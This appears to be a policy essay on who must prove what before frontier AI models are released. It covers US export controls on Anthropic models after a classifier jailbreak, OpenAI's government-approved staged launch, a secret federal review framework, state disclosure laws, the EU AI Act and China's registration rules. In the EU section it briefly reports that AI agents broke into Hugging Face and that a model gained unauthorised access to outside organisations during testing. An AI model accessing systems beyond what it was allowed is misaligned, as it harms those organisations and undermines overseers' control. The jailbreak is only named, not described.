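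However, officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what else a bypass might let people do. Only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. No weaker model could replace those abilities, so if somebody found a bypass that worked for every kind of attack, the correction for marginal risk would be small. Anthropic said no tester had found such a bypass, but it expected someone eventually would.

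The halt had some benefit, because Anthropic used it to train a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests, so some of the disruption continued after the halt ended.

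On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected users, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear at that point what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

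The withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

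Anthropic published a longer list of its own. It promised to:

- give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- quickly report significant jailbreaks and share the fixes for testing
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

Before June, the government could test Anthropic's models because the company cooperated. Cooperation was now also a condition of keeping them on sale.

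### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before the action against Anthropic. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the first release to go to a short list of partners and would be "approving access customer by customer". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

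OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the model did not cross its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said it had accepted the government's request as the quickest route to a broad release, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

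OpenAI continued its talks with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Altman later called the talks a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made many changes, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that the government had cleared the company to release the model. OpenAI released it to the public the next day.

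The government had no published standard for this decision, and the framework the order called for did not exist yet. The order also gave officials no say over expanding a model's release from trusted partners to the public. OpenAI could probably have refused without breaking any law, but it received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department shut down its rival's models.

| Step | Who had to show what | What happened without a decision |
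|---|---|---|
| 9 June: Anthropic launches its models | Anthropic had to satisfy only itself | The release went ahead |
| 12 June: the Commerce Department imposes controls | The department cited a national security risk but gave Anthropic no details | The models would have stayed available |
| 12 to 30 June: the controls apply | Anthropic had to satisfy the department, with no published standard | The models stayed offline, apart from the exemptions of 26 June |
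| 26 June to early July: OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 | OpenAI had to satisfy officials, with no published standard | The model stayed with approved customers |
| From 30 June: Anthropic operates under its undertakings | Anthropic has to keep its commitments | The models stay available unless the department reimposes controls |

A legal order shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic after it released its model, while a request shifted it to OpenAI before release.

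### Whether this amounts to licensing

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that the government's actions amount to de facto licensing, although no single step created such a system. The government showed that it could take a model off the market, decided who could use the next one and when, and then settled the rules in private. Conner sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer that considers saying no.

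Events before the controls give this argument some support. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive resisted. The request presumably came before 12 June, since the controls took the model offline anyway. A developer could conclude that if it refuses a government request, the government will order it to comply. But officials may have thought the Amazon report serious enough to justify both the request and the controls.

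Lawyers advising companies saw a similar risk. An analysis on Mondaq suggests that participation might become "de facto mandatory in practice", because a company that stays out could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

The administration describes its framework as voluntary, and clause (c) of the order supports this. It justified the controls on Anthropic by saying that hostile users, including foreign military and intelligence agencies, could bypass the safeguards. On the day it lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Supporters of the administration could add that export control is an established power and that both companies had their models on general release within three weeks. Many makers of new chemicals wait more than a year for EPA review.

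That comparison helps the administration on speed, but a licence does not have to be slow. It matters more that OpenAI waited for approval before its public release and that the government could impose a halt on Anthropic almost immediately. In both respects, the system worked as default halt as long as officials took an interest in a model. It is less clear how often they do. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, but gives no indication that the government restricted the launch.

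Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to leaving the decision to a president's discretion. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government halted Fable 5 because of the evidence or because of that dispute. Conner also imagines an administration giving early access to only one political party. Nobody has shown that this happened, but secret rules would make it hard to detect.

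Anthropic takes a position between Conner's and the administration's. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On 12 June it said that the directive did not meet those principles, and warned that nearly all new releases would stop if the government halted every developer's models over a single narrow jailbreak. After the controls ended, Anthropic repeated its call for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Such a law would benefit Anthropic if it prevented another sudden shutdown, but smaller competitors might find the requirements harder to meet.

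The Congressional Research Service presents Congress's basic choice as whether to keep voluntary reviews or make some testing compulsory. Conner proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He describes the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems. The Remote Access Security Act would settle whether export law covers models used over the internet, but by itself it would not set a standard for releasing them. The Congressional Research Service also mentions an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models.

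### A framework that only some companies have read

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish the text. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them," an official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration also cited national security and said the document was still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

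Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes parts of the framework, citing people familiar with the text. The framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them. Various officials carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

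The framework does not cover open models, so a developer could publish a powerful model's weights without review under the framework. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Reviewers then test nearly the same system the public will get. But a company with a finished model and a launch date has less time to fix the problems found by reviewers, who may come to treat the launch as the status quo.

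Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a selected group of companies. Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended but others were not invited. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 groups on the left and right asked the president to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthens the largest laboratories while everyone else works without seeing it.

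The complaint is reasonable, although small companies may be less affected than claimed, because many of them build models too weak for the framework to cover. The order also lets any developer ask whether a model qualifies. But a company that cannot read the rules must plan its product without knowing whether it will face a review, while its larger rivals can prepare for one. The choice of trusted partners can also distort competition, because a security firm with early access to a new model can improve its products before its competitors can.

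Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is easier to defend, because developers who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

Protect Democracy asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the 30 documents, which run to 60 pages:

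| Documents | Pages | Main reasons for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cites for its legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories about approved partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

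In its letter, the government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is a stronger claim than the official made in August, and the order classified only the benchmark, the threshold and related assessments. The documents may contain sensitive details, but the government also said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

The list is the best public evidence of how the government treated later models. It shows that officials were still clearing partners for pre-release access in mid-September, more than two months after GPT-5.6 reached the public, so customer-by-customer approval continued after the June emergency. The list does not name the models, so readers cannot tell from it whether the government reviewed a particular one, such as Astra, which OpenAI rated on 1 September as Critical for cyberattacks. It also does not show whether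 officials had to approve the later move from partners to the public, as they did with GPT-5.6.

### What published rules would have changed

A published standard would probably have made the largest difference to Fable 5. After the controls, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. With such a standard, the government might have asked for a new classifier without halting the model, or would at least have had to explain why it was halting the model despite a low score.

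With the standard, Anthropic would also have known what it had to prove. Instead, for 18 days it had to persuade officials without a public description of what would satisfy them. Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval suggests another benefit, because an evaluator that commits to a standard in advance cannot keep raising it when the applicant comes close to meeting it.

A notice period is harder to justify. If a jailbreak did give attackers the abilities of Mythos 5, even two days' warning could be dangerous. The FDA refused to give companies 48 hours' notice before stopping a trial for a similar reason. A rule could instead allow an immediate halt that expires unless the government presents its evidence. With a 14-day limit, the halt on Fable 5 would have ended on 26 June instead of 30 June, unless the government gave reasons that Anthropic and a court could examine. The limit would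 have saved little time, but it would have returned the burden of proof to the government.

A deadline might not have changed GPT-5.6's release date. If a 30-day limit on the whole process had started on 11 June, the day before the controls on Anthropic, it would have expired on 11 July, two days after the actual public release. But OpenAI and its customers would have known the latest likely date, and officials with doubts would have had to object openly before then. A deadline could also have delayed the release if officials had treated it as a target and used the full 30 days.

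The default would have mattered if the reviewers had still been undecided on day 30. OpenAI could have released the model under a published default-proceed rule without fear of defying the government. A published default-halt rule would have required it to wait, but everyone would have known that the reviews were compulsory and could have argued about that openly. The rules would also have needed to name one person or office to decide, since a developer dealing with several agencies cannot otherwise tell whose silence counts as permission.

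Publishing the present framework would not achieve all this, because the order creates no rights that a developer can enforce in court and leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. The government could publish a 30-day default-proceed rule and still send another letter on day 31. Only a statute, or a court ruling on how far export law extends, could prevent that.

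## Laws in American states, the European Union and China

Executive Order 14409 led to federal reviews under rules that most developers could not read. American states, the European Union and China have published their laws, so anyone can check what a developer must show before a release. Legislators in California and New York passed bans on releases that carried too much risk, but California's governor vetoed that state's ban and New York later removed its own. The remaining state laws mainly require developers to publish information.

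### California's vetoed ban

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. A developer could not release such a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban also applied to internal use for any purpose other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

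Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, keep detailed test records and take reasonable care over safeguards. No official had to approve the release. The developer judged the risk itself and had up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to submit a signed statement of compliance.

The bill had no rule for inconclusive results. If a trial neither ruled out the danger nor established it, as in Heron's case, the developer could have judged the risk reasonable and released the model. California's attorney general would have had to sue to challenge that decision, and would have carried the burden of proof. The ban would therefore have worked much like default proceed in unclear cases, although a court might have found that skipping an obvious follow-up test fell short of reasonable care.

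The California Legislature's earlier draft, from April 2024, relied more on ruling out danger. It exempted a model from most of the bill's duties if the developer made a "positive safety determination", meaning that the developer could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. If the result was unclear, the duties still applied. A California Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption and adding outside audits.

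Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* argues that under the later standard of reasonable care "no one ever has to 'prove' anything". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that existing negligence law already required such care from AI developers. Both were answering critics who thought the bill demanded the impossible. But by the same argument, the ban would have done little about a model whose danger nobody could establish.

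Brookings also describes an amendment, requested by Anthropic, under which the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text is less clear. It attaches a similar condition to the main fine, which could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, but it lists injunctions (court orders to do or stop something) without that condition. The state might have been able to ask a court to stop a release before harm was imminent, if it had learned of the danger in time.

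A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared that developer's safety protocol with those of developers with similarly powerful models. This would have put pressure on a developer that did less than its rivals, but not on the industry as a whole if every protocol was weak.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people would use them in risky settings.

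### New York's change of mind

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, similarly banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Deploy" included most internal use. The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

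Again, no official had to clear a model. When a human attacker did the harm, the Act held the developer responsible only if three further conditions were met: the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was a foreseeable result of them, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented it. These conditions would have made it harder for the state to show that a release was too dangerous because of possible misuse.

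According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

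The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer contains the ban. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a published "frontier AI framework" replaces the safety protocol in the original act. "Deploy" now means making a model available to a third party, so internal use no longer counts as deployment.

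One clause still resembles default halt, because it bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the programme's costs. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could file it without having tested its model. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

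### What a duty to disclose changes

New York's amendment closely follows California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. AGORA's database of AI laws includes the full text as *California SB 53* (2025). SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk no later than the model's release.

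SB 53 does not require the assessment to reach any particular conclusion. Heron's developer could report that it had not ruled out a dangerous gain and still release Heron immediately. The law gives state officials no power to hold the model, so the default is to proceed.

Disclosure can still give people who want to object some of the evidence they lack. A published summary would let an outside biologist see how wide Heron's range was and ask for a larger trial. The developer also risks a fine if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. But if the report is published with the model, most objections will come too late to prevent the release. Objections to an open-weight release would be more useful if the developer had to publish the report some weeks earlier.

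SB 53 also makes a company's own gate enforceable. A large developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Releasing Heron would break the law if its developer had promised to hold any model whose danger it could not rule out, but would be legal if the developer had promised only to "consider" the results. This gives a cautious company a reason to make its promises vaguer. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

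SB 53 gives some protection to employees who object if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that a protected disclosure more likely than not contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure, so the employee wins if the evidence on that point is balanced.

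This section protects an employee's disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not clearly protect the kind of conversation at issue in OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals.

SB 53 requires developers to send the state a confidential summary of their risk assessments for internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. A model could therefore be in use inside a company for weeks before the state learned of its risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in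 at another company that caused only modest damage might not qualify.

The law also addresses marginal risk. Developers can ignore the danger from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a broad category that includes today's chatbots. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model on the grounds that a rival's model provides similar information.

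### Illinois adds an auditor

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

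An audit would make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework without outsiders noticing. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, not whether its models are safe enough. Because audits are annual, the auditor may also examine a release months after it happened.

The Illinois Act requires a developer to publish its assessment by the time of release, but the developer can comply even if the assessment is inconclusive. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* wrongly describes the law as forcing companies to prove that their most powerful systems are safe before releasing them to the public.

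| Law | Ban on unreasonable risk | Incident reports | Yearly audit | Largest fine for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, including most internal use | 72 hours | From 2026 | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes, including most internal use | 72 hours | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
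| RAISE Act, amended | No | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 72 hours | From 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million in the version the Illinois General Assembly's Senate passed |

A $1 million fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, so the reporting laws depend more on publicity and companies' wish to avoid a court case than on the fine.

### Three layers of European law

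The EU's AI Act sets different defaults for AI systems with risky uses and for the general-purpose models behind them.

The strictest default applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. The gate is default halt, because a provider may not put such a system on the market until it has completed a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, but an independent body must take part for some products, including many medical devices and some biometric systems. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

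The Act does not require this assessment for a general-purpose model merely because the model is powerful. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. A developer that disagrees must present substantiated arguments. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but does not need a licence.

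The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, adds a gate. According to METR's comparison of company policies, signatories may go ahead only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that elicitation was weak. If Heron's developer had signed, the model's wide range would count against release, but the developer would choose the criteria and decide whether Heron met them. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model but don't have to wait for a reply before releasing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

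Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to evaluate these models itself and to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Developers do not need its approval to release a model. To demand safeguards after an evaluation, the Commission must have a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, which puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Its penalties are much stronger than those of the American states, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, or €600 million for a company that sells €20 billion a year.

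### Whether a test before release counts

The first dispute over these powers concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and tests in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), drawing partly on a Euronews report, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

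Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not reach these incidents because they happened during testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that does not fit an accidental break-in well.

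The Commission also has an argument, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Whether the exclusion applies may also depend on which model was under test, since it is harder to apply to one already on the market.

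If the lawyers are right, a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months before most of its European duties began. A gate at market entry would not prevent the model from escaping during that time. The code covers some of this gap, because signatories also promise not to continue developing or using a model whose risks they have not found acceptable. But even if the Commission is right, a developer will not need its permission to begin a test.

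### China's registration of public services

In China, a regulator has to act before most public chatbots can launch. Under interim measures in force since 15 August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

In practice, companies wait for clearance before launching, although the written rules could be read as letting them launch first. Baidu, for example, offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited testers from March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, after receiving approval. A draft of the measures from April 2023 required the assessment before a service opened, but the final text left out the word "before". The measures also refer to older rules on algorithms, which allow a company to register within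 ten working days after a service starts.

While an application is pending, a company can continue development and limited testing but cannot open the service to the general public. The measures set no deadline after which an application is automatically approved if the regulator has not responded. Apps that call an already registered model go through a simpler local procedure.

A technical standard from February 2024 indicates what providers have to show. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, but no more than 5% of those it should. The standard therefore limits both wrong answers to prohibited questions and wrong refusals of permitted ones, which is rare among rules for AI gates. Most of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial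 rights, so a service could pass without anyone learning whether it helps novices make a biological weapon.

The CAC reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Local offices had also registered 105 apps built on other companies' models by the end of 2024. These totals show that default halt did not prevent a large market from developing. They exclude applications that officials refused or companies abandoned, so nobody can calculate an approval rate from them.

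The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so this gate does not apply to internal use. The same may be true in Europe.

### Who must prove what

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) and the first RAISE Act | The state must show that a release carries unreasonable risk | A court | The release goes ahead |
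| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | The developer must disclose its risk assessment but need not show that the model is safe | The public and a state office | The release goes ahead |
| EU conformity assessment | The provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Usually itself, sometimes an independent body | The system waits |
| EU code of practice | The signatory must find the systemic risks acceptable | Itself, with a report to the AI Office | The model waits for the company's finding, but not for the AI Office |
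| The Commission's powers over general-purpose models | The Commission must have grounds to intervene | The developer, and EU judges if it appeals | The model stays on the market |
| China's registration | The provider must show that a public service meets the security requirements | The CAC | The service waits |
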